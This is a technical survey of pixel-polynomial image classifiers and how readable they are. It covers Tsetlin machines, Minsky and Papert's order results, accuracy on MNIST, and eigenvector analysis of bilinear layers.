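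The restriction makes models use fewer inputs. Bien and colleagues predicted whether olive oils came from Southern Apulia, using measurements of eight fatty acids in 572 samples. When both models had about five nonzero coefficients, the restricted model used four acids on average and the all-pairs lasso used six, so the restriction would save a laboratory two measurements. A camera records every pixel anyway, so for images the only benefit is that the reader has fewer pixels to look at. The oil data had only 36 candidate terms, compared with 307,720 for a small image.

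Preparation of the data matters here too. Bien and colleagues rescale each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before multiplying. If the mean values of a and d are m and k, the product becomes proportional to

(a − m)·(d − k) = ad − k·a − m·d + mk.

One selected product thus becomes a pixel product, two single-pixel terms and a constant. Anyone interpreting the coefficients in terms of actual brightness must first convert them back.

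### Rules over black-and-white pixels

The Tsetlin machine also selects its own products, but it expresses them as logical rules and does not use calculus to minimise an error. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) builds it from a simple learning device that M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A threshold first turns every pixel on or off. The machine then learns clauses, which are conditions joined by "and", such as "a is on and b is off". Each condition is called a literal, and each pixel has two, so a 784-pixel image has 1,568 literals. Half of the clauses vote for a class when they hold, and half vote against it. The machine chooses the class with the highest total. In newer versions, each clause also has a weight.

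For every literal in every clause, the machine keeps a counter that runs from 1 to 2N. The clause includes the literal if the counter is above N and leaves it out otherwise. Training moves these counters up and down. The rules for a clause that votes for its class are:

| Training image | Does the clause hold? | Change to the counters |
|---|---|---|
| From the class | Yes | True literals move towards inclusion; false ones move towards exclusion with probability 1/s |
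| From the class | No | All literals move towards exclusion with probability 1/s |
| From another class | Yes | False literals that the clause leaves out move towards inclusion |
| From another class | No | None |

For clauses that vote against the class, the rules for the two kinds of image are swapped. The user chooses s, and a larger value produces longer, more specific clauses.

Suppose a clause for diagonals consists only of "a is on". It also wrongly holds for the top row, where a and b are on. The literals that are false for that picture ("c is on", "d is on", "a is off" and "b is off") each move one step towards inclusion. If only "d is on" was one step away from being included, the clause becomes "a is on and d is on", which still holds for the diagonal but no longer for the top row.

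For each image, the machine updates a random subset of the clauses. It updates each clause of the correct class with probability (T − v)/2T, where v is that class's current vote total, limited to the range from −T to T. It also picks one wrong class at random and updates each of its clauses with probability (T + u)/2T, where u is that class's vote total, limited in the same way. Once a pattern has about T votes, training on it nearly stops, so the remaining clauses can learn other patterns.

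Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues (2019), in *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, tested a version in which each clause looks at small patches and holds if any patch matches, and can also include conditions on where the patch lies. One of their tests is very close to the four-pixel task. In 4-by-4-pixel images, the upper right corner contains either a diagonal or a straight line, the other twelve pixels are random, and 40% of the training labels are wrong. With 40 clauses per class, the machine classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.05% for a simple convolutional network.

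A Tsetlin machine without patches is a pixel polynomial of high degree, written compactly. For pixels that are only on or off, "and" is multiplication and "b is off" is 1 − b, so "a is on and b is off" equals a·(1 − b) = a − ab. Each "off" condition doubles the number of monomials when the clause is multiplied out. One pattern that Granmo and colleagues print, for the upper left part of a 0, requires about fifty pixels to be off and would expand to roughly a quadrillion monomials. As a clause, it fits into a 10 by 10 grid of symbols, so how readable a polynomial is can depend heavily on how it is written.

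Current accuracies are well above those of the 2020 polynomial. *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) compares six software packages using other researchers' published settings. *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (Hnilov, 2025) reports the highest accuracies on images of clothes.

| Version | Clauses per class | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, weighted (Thambawita and colleagues) | 2,000 | 98.15% | not tested |
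| Patches, weighted (Thambawita and colleagues) | 2,000 | 99.11% | 90.06% |
| Patches, weighted (Granmo and colleagues) | 250 | 98.82% | 88.25% |
| Patches, weighted (Granmo and colleagues) | 8,000 | 99.33% | 91.18% |
| Fuzzy (Hnilov) | 2 | not tested | 92.18% |
| Fuzzy (Hnilov) | 20 | not tested | 93.19% |
| Fuzzy, with altered copies of the training images (Hnilov) | 8,000 | not tested | 94.68% |

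Hnilov's model has only two clauses per class, but each clause may contain up to 1,200 literals, which makes the model hard to read. The literals come from passing the image through fixed edge-detecting filters and thresholding the results, so they don't represent individual pixels.

The fuzzy clauses also work differently from "and" rules. A clause starts with one vote per literal, up to a limit, and loses one vote for each literal that fails. If the clause is no longer than the limit, its vote is the number of true literals, so a clause with 20 literals of which 10 fail still casts 10 votes. This is a sum and contains no products. In all three models for clothes, the limit equals the intended maximum length of a clause, so their accuracy is stronger evidence about edge filters followed by sums than about logical rules.

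Researchers have shown less about how interpretable these machines are than about how accurate they are. Granmo prints one pattern for the digit 1, with each pixel marked as on (1), off (0) or either (*), and calls it relatively easy to interpret compared with a neural network. Granmo and colleagues print ten patterns from a machine with 80,000 clauses and say they chose them to show how several patterns form a complete digit. The software by Thambawita and colleagues can print every rule in words. On a small artificial task it recovers the rule that generated the data, but for MNIST they show maps of pixel importance and a few heavily weighted clauses.

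In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) point out that individual clauses cannot explain a prediction without considering how they interact. Their machine shares 2,500 clauses among the ten digits and reaches 98.5% accuracy on MNIST. To explain one prediction, they take the clauses that favour the class and hold for the image, place each clause's literals where it matched, and add them up into a coloured picture. They apply the same method to photographs of faces and show the results next to heat maps from a convolutional network, but they do not test whether either kind of picture helps people predict the model's answer.

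They also add up all the clauses that favour a class to produce a single picture of it. This sum doesn't show which pixels had to be on at the same time. In the four-pixel task, the clauses "a and d" and "b and c" identify the diagonals, and their sum is a picture with all four pixels equally bright. The clauses for the rows, "a and b" and "c and d", produce the same picture.

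## What low-degree pixel polynomials can and cannot recognise

The summed picture loses the diagonals because a sum of single pixels has degree 1 and the task needs degree 2. Other image properties need a higher degree, and for some the degree has to grow with the number of pixels. A classifier restricted to a short list of simple terms cannot recognise those properties.

### The degree that a property requires

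Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, studied pictures whose pixels are either on or off. They defined the order of a yes-or-no property as the smallest k for which some weighted sum of functions, each depending on at most k pixels, exceeds a cutoff exactly when the picture has the property. Any function of k on-or-off pixels can be written as a polynomial of degree at most k in those pixels. For example, "a or d" is a + d − ad. The order is therefore the lowest degree at which a pixel polynomial can classify every possible picture correctly.

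In the four-pixel example, "the picture is a diagonal" has order 2. A weighted sum of single pixels cannot recognise the diagonals, but the polynomial ad + bc − ab − cd can, because it equals 1 for both diagonals and 0 or −1 for the other fourteen pictures.

Several properties that sound global have a low order. For example, a classifier can recognise pictures with exactly one pixel on by adding up all the pixels and subtracting twice the sum of all products of two different pixels. With m pixels on, the score is m·(2 − m), which is 1 for m = 1 and zero or less for any other number. Convexity has order 3 at most, because the classifier only needs to look for two pixels that are on but whose midpoint is off.

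The first of these recipes needs products of distant pixels. Suppose every product has to fit in a small window, like the 3 by 3 window that Emschwiller and colleagues used. Switching on a pixel p in a blank picture must raise the score above the cutoff. A picture with only a distant pixel q on is already above the cutoff. Switching on p there raises the score by the same amount, because no term contains both pixels, so the polynomial wrongly accepts a picture with two pixels on. Minsky and Papert use the same argument to show that polynomials limited to small windows cannot recognise connected shapes.

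### Parity and connectedness

Parity, meaning whether the number of on pixels is odd, is the extreme case because its order for n pixels is n. The proof starts with a polynomial of degree K that scores above zero for every odd picture and at or below zero for every even one. Shuffling the pixels doesn't change how many are on, so the polynomial still classifies every picture correctly after any shuffle. The sum of its scores over all possible shuffles is therefore also above zero for odd pictures and at or below zero for even ones. In this sum, all monomials with the same number of pixels have the same coefficient, because some shuffle turns any one of them into any other.

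A picture with m pixels on switches on C(m, j) of the monomials with j pixels. The total is therefore

b0 + b1·m + b2·C(m, 2) + … + bK·C(m, K),

which is a polynomial of degree K or less in the single number m. As m goes from 0 to n, this polynomial must cross a level just above zero n times. A polynomial of degree K can cross a level at most K times, so K is at least n.

For four pixels the solution gives each pixel the coefficient 1, each pair −2, each triple 4 and abcd −8. For 784 pixels, every product of different pixels has to appear. If odd pictures must score at least 1 and even ones at most 0, the last coefficient is at least 2^783 in size, a number with 236 digits. (The bound is proved in Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, a modern walk through the book that Minsky and Papert later wrote.)

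A network with one hidden layer needs only 784 hidden units to tell whether the number of on pixels is odd. In Minsky and Papert's construction, the first unit outputs 1 if at least one pixel is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on, and the network adds the outputs with alternating signs. With m pixels on, the first m units output 1, so the sum is 1 if m is odd and 0 if it is even. A low-degree polynomial therefore can't imitate every small network.

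Nobody sorts digits or coats by parity, but whether a shape is in one piece is a more natural question. Call a picture connected if one can walk between any two on pixels by stepping across shared edges. Take a picture seven pixels high and four wide, and switch on all of rows 1, 3, 5 and 7. The picture is connected exactly when each of the three rows in between has at least one pixel on. Compare two such pictures:

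| On pixels in rows 2, 4 and 6 | Total | Pairs in the same row | Pairs in different rows | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| 0, 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | No |

Exchanging the three rows, or shuffling pixels within them, does not affect connectedness, so we can again add up the scores over all these rearrangements. At degree 2 the total depends only on the three counts in the table, which are the same for both pictures, so no polynomial of degree 2 can recognise connectedness, even on 28 pixels. Minsky and Papert prove that the required degree grows at least roughly as the square root of the number of pixels.

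One topological quantity does have a low degree. The Euler number is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes, and Liu gives its formula:

(on pixels) − (adjacent pairs of on pixels) + (2 by 2 blocks of on pixels).

The last count uses products of four pixels, so the degree is 4. A cleanly written 8 has an Euler number of −1, a 0, 6 or 9 has 0, and a 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7 has 1. On a 28 by 28 image the polynomial has 3,025 terms, but a reader can understand it at once because every coefficient is 1 or −1 and follows a simple rule. It is also fragile, because one stray dot adds a piece and gives an 8 the score of a 0. Liu also reports a theorem that if the order of a topological property stays bounded as images grow, the property depends on the Euler number alone. A polynomial of fixed degree therefore can't count pieces and holes separately on images of every size.

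Joining two simple conditions can also require a high-degree polynomial. "More pixels are on in region A than in region C" has order 1, and so does the same statement about regions B and C. Minsky and Papert prove that the order needed to require both at once grows without limit as the regions grow. A network can compute each condition in one unit and check in the next layer whether both hold. People often explain a decision by joining conditions with "and", so a low-degree polynomial may be unable to express some explanations that people find easy to follow.

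### Why a 6 and a 9 can get the same score

These results concern exact answers on every possible picture, but a useful classifier only has to do well on typical ones. Requiring the classifier to ignore an object's position imposes a different limit, which applies to greyscale images as well as black-and-white ones.

Suppose a polynomial of degree 2 must give an image the same score wherever it is shifted within the frame. Assume that the background is black and that the shape never runs off the edge. A shift moves each pair of pixels to another pair with the same displacement, such as "three to the right and one down". For the score to stay the same, all pairs with the same displacement need the same coefficient, a condition that Giles and Maxwell (1987), in *Learning, invariance, and generalization in high-order neural networks*, derive for classifiers of this kind. The score then reduces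 to

w0 + w1·(total brightness) + Σ w(δ)·A(δ), with A(δ) = Σ x(p)·x(p + δ),

where p runs over positions and δ over displacements. A is the autocorrelation, which measures how well the image matches a copy of itself moved by δ. At degree 1 the last sum is missing, and Giles, Griffin and Maxwell (1987), in *Encoding Geometric Invariances in Higher-Order Neural Networks*, call the result trivial because it responds only to the average input.

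Now turn the image upside down by half a turn, so that the brightness at p becomes x(−p). The new autocorrelation is

Σ x(−p)·x(−p − δ).

Substituting q = −p − δ turns this into Σ x(q + δ)·x(q), which is A(δ) again. The total brightness is also unchanged, so every image gets the same score as its upside-down copy, whatever the coefficients are. If a 9 has exactly the shape of a 6 turned upside down, no polynomial of this kind can tell them apart.

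The four-pixel grid, placed on a larger black background, gives a small example of the same thing. Rotating the picture with a, b and c lit by half a turn produces the picture with b, c and d lit. Each picture has one horizontal, one vertical and one diagonal pair of lit pixels, with the diagonal running from b to c, so the pair counts agree.

A product of three pixels separates them. A pixel, its right neighbour and the pixel directly below the first are all on together once in the first picture and never in the second. The degree-3 counterpart of the autocorrelation, called the triple correlation, multiplies the image by two shifted copies of itself. Yellott and Iverson (1992), in *Uniqueness properties of higher-order autocorrelation functions*, show that it determines any image of finite size except for its position. They also construct pairs of different images with the same triple correlation,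 but those images are infinite in size.

A convolutional layer that squares its filter outputs has the same limit. Adding up the squares over all positions gives a shift-invariant polynomial of degree 2, so a picture and its upside-down copy get equal scores. The usual nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the limit. For example, a filter can add up a pixel, its right neighbour and the pixel below, then subtract 2. After negative results become zero, the sum over all positions is 1 for the picture with a, b and c on and 0 for its upside-down copy.

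The limit does not affect a polynomial with separate coefficients for fixed pixel positions. Even at degree 1, such a polynomial can use the fact that a centred 6 has more ink in its lower half. Pair counts can also reveal position if they include the background and the edges of the frame. *Every discrete, finite image is uniquely determined by its dipole histogram* proves that the counts for every displacement and pair of colours identify an image completely. The limit therefore matters when objects can appear anywhere in the image, unlike in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose makers centred them.

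Giles and Maxwell showed that degree 3 can work in practice. They trained a single third-order unit to tell a T from a C, each drawn within a 3 by 3 square and placed anywhere, in several orientations, on a 10 by 10 grid. They regard this as a third-order problem. The unit was shift-invariant and only multiplied pixels within a 3 by 3 window, which left fewer than 81 weights to learn. Starting from random weights, it learned the task in one to ten passes over the training examples.

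Giles and Maxwell also report a case in which the learned weights were readable. The inputs were rows of nine pixels containing either two or three separate runs of on pixels. After they trained a second-order unit and ignored its small weights, the large ones formed an explicit formula for counting edges, built from products of neighbouring pixels. They say this is unsurprising, since they had designed the unit for the problem. The case shows that people can work out a method from the coefficients when only a few products are needed and the designer knows roughly what to expect.

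### Accuracy on handwritten digits

On MNIST, low-degree polynomials do better than the theory might suggest. *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets* (Cheng, Matloff and colleagues, 2019) reports the most favourable results for degree 2. Its best figures came from first reducing each image to its principal components, weighted sums of pixels chosen to capture as much of the variation between images as possible.

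Researchers had tried the same idea two decades earlier. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) compared a quadratic classifier on 40 components with support vector classifiers and with LeNet, an early family of convolutional networks. LeCun's list of published results in *MNIST handwritten digit database* gives the degrees of the support vector classifiers.

| Classifier | Reported by | Test accuracy on MNIST |
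|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 1 | Cheng and colleagues | 86.9% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | Cheng and colleagues | 97.1% |
| Degree 2 on 35 components | Cheng and colleagues | 98.0% |
| Degree 2 on 50 components | Cheng and colleagues | 98.5% |
| Degree 2 on 100 components | Cheng and colleagues | 98.7% |
| Degree 2 on 40 components | LeCun | 96.7% |
| Support vectors, degree 4, slanted digits straightened | LeCun | 98.9% |
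| Support vectors, degree 9, with distorted training copies | LeCun | 99.2% |
| LeNet-1 | LeCun | 98.3% |
| LeNet-4 | LeCun | 98.9% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted training copies | LeCun | 99.2% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined, with distorted training copies | LeCun | 99.3% |

Going from degree 1 to degree 2 raised accuracy by about ten points for Cheng and colleagues, but only by about five in the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, where the best weighted sum of single pixels already reached 92.9%. The way a model is fitted can therefore matter almost as much as its degree. Fitting may also partly explain why LeCun's quadratic classifier on 40 components was less accurate than Cheng and colleagues' on 35. The choice of test images is another possible reason, since Cheng and colleagues describe splitting their datasets themselves, whereas the standard MNIST test digits come from different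 writers than the training digits. Both classifiers were more accurate than the 2020 polynomial, which reached 95.94% using only products of pixels that fit in a small window.

The table also shows how many terms and how much computation the 1990s polynomials needed to match the networks. On 784 pixels, there are about 16 billion monomials up to degree 4 and about 3 × 10^20 up to degree 9. LeCun calls listing the products explicitly impractical for this reason, and the support vector classifiers reached these degrees only by using kernels. One standard support vector classifier took about 14 million multiplications and additions per digit. A compressed version cut this to 650,000, still about 60% more than LeNet-5. LeNet-1 did better than the quadratic classifier on 40 components with only about 2,600 free weights.

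LeCun finds the accuracy of support vector classifiers remarkable because they use no knowledge of how images are laid out. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same scrambled order would not affect them, but it would hurt a convolutional network, whose filters rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. By 2009, classifiers with polynomial kernels on raw pixels were among the best for digits, according to *Fast and Accurate Digit Classification* (Maji and Malik, 2009). Maji and Malik reached 99.21% accuracy with a much faster classifier that adds up separate functions of its inputs. Those inputs were counts of edge directions in blocks of the image, so better inputs had replaced the pixel products.

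### What components do to the list of terms

The 98.7% result looks like a compact model, with 5,150 coefficients per class and a constant. But each component is itself a weighted sum of pixels, so the model is also a quadratic in pixels. Write component k as

zk = Σ vki·(xi − mi),

where mi is the average brightness of pixel i and vki is its weight. Multiplying zk by zl gives a product for every pair of pixels that have nonzero weights, as well as single pixels and a constant. The expansion is exact, and nearly every pixel that varies between images takes part in it.

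The result fits in an interaction matrix, a symmetric table with a row and a column for each pixel. The entry for two different pixels is half the coefficient of their product, because the pair appears twice, and the diagonal contains the coefficients of the squares. If V is the table of component weights, with 100 rows and 784 columns, and B is the 100 by 100 interaction matrix for the components, then the interaction matrix for the pixels is

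W = Vᵀ·B·V.

The matrix of pixel-product coefficients has rank at most 100, so all 784 of its rows are weighted sums of the same 100 rows. The 308,504 pixel coefficients can't vary independently because 5,150 numbers determine them all.

The four-pixel model shows this in miniature. The two sums a − c and d − b capture all the variation among the two diagonals and the two rows, so they can serve as its principal components. Their product,

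(a − c)·(d − b) = ad + bc − ab − cd,

is one term in components and four terms in pixels. The single term is easy to read here because each component is a difference between two pixels. A component of real digits spreads its weights over much of the image, and a person who reads "component 12 times component 31" must first work out what both of those patterns mean. The person can choose between a shorter list with vaguer terms and a very long list with precise ones, but both describe the same function.

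### Are networks polynomials anyway?

Cheng and colleagues also defend polynomials on theoretical grounds, arguing that ordinary neural networks are essentially polynomial regressions. If every unit squares its weighted sum, the outputs of the first three layers have degrees 2, 4 and 8. For other nonlinear functions, they rely on a theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a bounded range.

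That theorem puts no useful limit on the degree. The approximation can also fail badly outside the chosen range, so each layer's outputs must stay where the next layer's approximation holds. The function that replaces negative numbers with zero is hard to approximate because it is exactly flat on one side, and only constant polynomials are flat over an interval. A network with one hidden layer of 784 simple units can compute parity, which requires a polynomial of degree 784. The theoretical argument therefore gives little reason to expect a degree-2 polynomial to match a network.

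The image experiments also provide little support. Cheng and colleagues call their MNIST results preliminary and list no network alongside them. They compare the results with 98.6%, the best published accuracy when they ran the tests, and note that the record had since passed 99%. For Fashion-MNIST they report similar success but give no figures. They treat convolutional networks as a separate topic and regard convolutions as preprocessing that could also be applied before a polynomial.

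Raising the degree does not always help either. In another test, Cheng and colleagues predicted athletes' rankings in a fitness competition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was about 0.07 at degrees 1 and 2, 0.30 at degree 3 and 87 at degree 4. They attribute the larger errors to inputs that had become almost exact combinations of each other, and they had fitted these models without penalising large coefficients. The degree-9 digit classifier shows that high degrees can work with a suitable fitting method.

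### From centred digits to photographs

The images in the table are all small, grey and centred, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how well the polynomials would classify ordinary photographs. The number of terms also grows with image size. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32 by 32 colour images, each with 3,072 values (red, green and blue for every pixel). A full polynomial of degree 2 for these images has about 4.7 million coefficients per class, but there are only 50,000 training images. ImageNet's standard classification task has 1,000 classes, and networks often take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, the polynomial would have about 11.3 billion coefficients per class, or 11.3 trillion in all.

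Principal components can reduce these numbers, but the components are still tied to fixed positions, while a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. A polynomial with a separate coefficient for each pair of positions has to learn the dog again everywhere it can appear. By contrast, LeCun estimates that the convolutional network LeNet-5 still recognises a digit moved up or down by about half its height, changed in size by up to a factor of two, or rotated by up to 30 degrees.

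Building in shift-invariance at degree 2 avoids that but discards too much. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. The autocorrelation fixes the strength of each wave but, as Yellott and Iverson point out, gives no information about the phases, which determine how the waves line up. Edges and outlines depend on that alignment. Shifting the waves in a photograph at random, while keeping their strengths, produces something that looks like cloudy noise. If shifts wrap around at the edges of the frame, every shift-invariant polynomial of degree 2 gives this noise the same score as the photograph.

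Backgrounds also cause a problem, even for simple shapes. According to Liu's account of Minsky and Papert's book, the property "the picture is a horizontal line across the frame" has order 2, but "the picture contains such a line", which allows other pixels to be on, has no bounded order. The same is true of a hollow square among other shapes.

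## Reading the fitted coefficients

A person can use the coefficients of a pixel polynomial to explain one prediction or describe a whole class. Explaining a prediction requires only arithmetic, but describing a class requires pictures, because no one can take in thousands of coefficients as a list.

### One prediction

To explain a score, multiply each coefficient by the value of its monomial in the image, sort the results by size and add them up. Take the four-term model ad + bc − ab − cd and an image with a = 0.9, b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and d = 0.8:

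| Term | Coefficient | Value in the image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ad | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| ab | −1 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| cd | −1 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| bc | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Score** | | | **0.48** |

The terms in this list sum exactly to the score. They also show how changing the image would change the score. Blackening pixel a removes every term that contains a, here 0.72 and −0.18, so the score drops by 0.54 to −0.06.

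With several classes, it is more useful to list each term's contribution to the difference between two scores than to each score separately. To explain why a model chose "coat" over "shirt", a reader can subtract the shirt coefficient from the coat coefficient for each term, then multiply the result by the term's value in the image. A product with the same large coefficient in both classes would top both separate lists, although it has no influence on the choice between them.

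For a real digit, the list of terms that contribute to the score is very long. If 157 pixels are lit (a fifth of the image), 12,403 of the 307,720 single pixels and pairs are not zero, which would fill about 250 pages with one term per line and 50 lines a page. The model of Emschwiller and colleagues multiplies only nearby pixels, so its list for the same digit would have at most 2,041 lines after merging duplicate terms. Sorting the lines helps only if a few of them make up most of the score.

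Splitting each pair's contribution equally between its two pixels shortens the list of contributions, and the totals can be drawn as a picture. In the example, a gets 0.27, b −0.08, c −0.03 and d 0.32, which still add up to 0.48. A digit then needs one picture of 784 values, but the picture no longer shows which pixels had to be bright together.

### Coefficients as pictures

A whole class has no pixel values to multiply the coefficients by, so the reader has to look at the coefficients themselves. The single-pixel coefficients can be drawn as a picture, each at its pixel's position, for example in blue if positive and red if negative. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, point out that among all inputs with the same sum of squared values, the one with this picture's pattern raises the single-pixel part of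 the score the most.

Pair coefficients need more than one picture. Berkes and Wiskott draw one for each pixel, containing its coefficients with all the other pixels, and place it at that pixel's position. An image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 such pictures, and each pair appears twice. Alternatively, one can draw a picture for each offset, such as "one to the right", and put each pair's coefficient at the position of its first pixel. The four-term model then looks like this:

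| Position of the second pixel | Pairs | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One to the right | ab, cd | −1, −1 |
| One down | ac, bd | 0, 0 |
| One to the right and one down | ad | 1 |
| One to the left and one down | bc | 1 |

Two bright pixels side by side count as evidence against a diagonal, two on a slant count as evidence for it, and two in the same column have no effect. A full set of pairs on a 28 by 28 image has 1,512 possible offsets between the two pixels, which is too many to look through. If both pixels must fit in a 3 by 3 window, there are only 12 offsets, so 13 pictures, including one for single pixels, would display every coefficient of a class.

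Berkes and Wiskott used their pictures to study functions of 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images, which they had trained as a model of cells in the visual cortex. In one function, each pixel's picture resembled a four-leaf clover centred on that pixel, with two opposite leaves positive and the other two negative. They concluded, and further analysis confirmed, that lines along the positive leaves raise the output and lines at right angles to them lower it. In another function, the signs in the top half of the patch were the reverse of those in the bottom half. A vertical edge gave a strong positive output in the bottom half, a strong negative output in the top half, and only a weak output when it ran through both. Readers can therefore find a rule in coefficient pictures, at least when the same arrangement repeats from pixel to pixel.

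### From products to patterns

The interaction matrix offers a more compact description. For the two-term score ad + bc it is

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| **d** | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern, with one weight per pixel, that the matrix only rescales when multiplied by it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. For example, multiplying the matrix by the pattern (1, 0, 0, 1) gives (½, 0, 0, ½), so a + d is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. A symmetric matrix for n pixels has n eigenvectors at right angles to each other, and once each is scaled to length 1, the pair part of the score equals

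λ1·(v1·x)² + λ2·(v2·x)² + … + λn·(vn·x)²,

where λ1 is the first eigenvalue and v1·x measures how well the image x matches the first pattern (multiply the two pixel by pixel and add up). All the products of different pixels have turned into squared matches.

For ad + bc, the patterns a + d and b + c have eigenvalue ½, and a − d and b − c have eigenvalue −½. Scaling each pattern to length 1 means dividing it by √2, so

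ad + bc = ¼·(a + d)² + ¼·(b + c)² − ¼·(a − d)² − ¼·(b − c)².

| Pixels on | ¼·(a + d)² | ¼·(b + c)² | −¼·(a − d)² | −¼·(b − c)² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| a only | ¼ | 0 | −¼ | 0 | 0 |

The readable units are now patterns instead of named products. That is a loss here, because someone who looked only at the first pattern would conclude that pixel a alone counts in favour of a diagonal, when the third pattern cancels that contribution exactly. The decomposition is also not unique here, because two patterns share each eigenvalue. Replacing a + d and b + c with a + b + c + d and a + d − b − c, suitably scaled, gives the same score.

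In the four-term model, patterns do much better:

ad + bc − ab − cd = ¼·(a + d − b − c)² − ¼·(a + b − c − d)².

Two of the four eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the other two are zero. The pattern for 1 compares the two diagonals, and the pattern for −1 compares the two rows. The match with each pattern is squared, so it does not matter which diagonal or row is brighter. These two patterns replace four products and are almost a verbal description of the task.

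Single-pixel terms do not fit into the matrix directly. One can draw them separately or add an extra pixel that always equals 1, which turns x3 into the pair "x3 times the extra pixel". Berkes and Wiskott warn that in general these terms cannot be neglected. They combine both kinds of term by computing the input that gives the highest score at a chosen strength. If f lists the single-pixel coefficients, W is the interaction matrix and I is the identity matrix, that input is

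x = (μI − 2W)⁻¹·f,

with the number μ adjusted until x has the right strength. For very faint inputs the result looks like the picture of single-pixel coefficients, and for very strong ones like the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It may be unlike any real image. It can even contain negative brightness, as the pattern a + d − b − c does at b and c.

With 784 pixels, each class can have 784 patterns, so the method only helps if most eigenvalues are close to zero. In the function with the clover-shaped pictures, the five largest positive eigenvalues declined gradually (6.56, 6.54, 4.72, 4.64 and 3.81). Berkes and Wiskott could interpret the first two patterns and the last two, which were striped patches at right angles to the first, but found the rest hard to interpret directly, although some had a strong effect on the output.

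### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) applied this decomposition to image classifiers in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a layered network without sliding filters. In a bilinear layer, each unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them. A single unit can compute the whole four-term model as (a − c)·(d − b).

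Pearce and colleagues' digit classifier turns 784 pixels into 512 weighted sums, passes these through 512 bilinear units and adds up the results with a separate set of weights for each of the ten digits. It has no other nonlinear function and no constants, so each digit's score is exactly a pixel polynomial of degree 2, made up of squared pixels and products of two pixels. About 931,000 weights determine the roughly 3.1 million coefficients of the ten polynomials. They trained the weights by gradient descent and usually added random noise to the images during training.

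In *Bilinear Decomposition*, a short summary of the work, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues call the interaction matrix hard to visualise for images. Instead of trying to read the products, they computed the eigenvectors for the 512 sums and converted them into pixel pictures using the first layer's weights. The score is still an exact sum of squared matches, but the pictures are not the eigenvectors of the 784 by 784 pixel matrix, which would split the same score differently.

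### What the patterns look like

The researchers judged by eye what the patterns show. For digits, they report that the most important positive pattern either emphasises a stroke typical of that digit or resembles the whole digit. For 5, the first two positive patterns respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the lower part. The negative patterns are less intuitive, but one responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. For clothes, the patterns pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

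An image gets a large squared match if it matches either the positive or the negative areas of a pattern, but a small one if it matches both, so one pattern can have two meanings. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), describes a pattern for the digit 1 whose positive area is a 1 with one slant and whose negative area is a 1 with another. The three images that best match the most important positive pattern for 1 are all 4s, so a reader who named that pattern "1" from its picture would be wrong about which images match it best. The researchers expect a negative pattern, which responds to a horizontal line in the middle, to cancel the effect of these matches.

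Pearce and colleagues also listed the contributions to the scores for two test digits, using patterns in place of products. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, so the negative patterns decided the classification. The strongest of them took 0.72 off the score for 5, but more than 2 off each of the other scores. The second digit was a 2 that the model classified as a 7. Its straight top and steep diagonal stroke gave the leading pattern for 7 a contribution of 4.67, compared with 1.81 for the leading pattern for 2. The contributions are exact, but the explanation of which strokes caused them comes from looking at the pictures. They did not test whether other people would describe the patterns in the same way or could use them to predict the model's classifications.

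### What the researchers measured

In the 2024 paper, keeping only ten patterns per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The loss reported in the later paper is 0.01% with "only a handful". Using ten patterns would shorten the list of contributions to a digit's score from more than 12,000 entries to ten, though each entry would then refer to a picture of 784 weights.

Pearce and colleagues trained five models of each size and compared their patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns at right angles. The most important pattern for each digit had an average similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, and similarity was generally higher for larger models. The 2024 paper also compared models of different sizes by finding the best match for each pattern. Between models with 300 and 30 units, the top patterns had a similarity of only 0.5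 to 0.6, although some of the matched pictures still looked alike. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), a later study of language models, found that the space covered by the recovered patterns was stable even though the individual patterns differed.

Noise during training greatly affected how readable the patterns were. Patterns trained without noise had strong weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which are rarely lit in MNIST. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns chance details of its training images. As they raised the noise in steps, the patterns looked more and more like digits, but the model with the most digit-like patterns was the least accurate of the five. Test accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.1%, stayed there, then fell to 97.8% and 97.2%.

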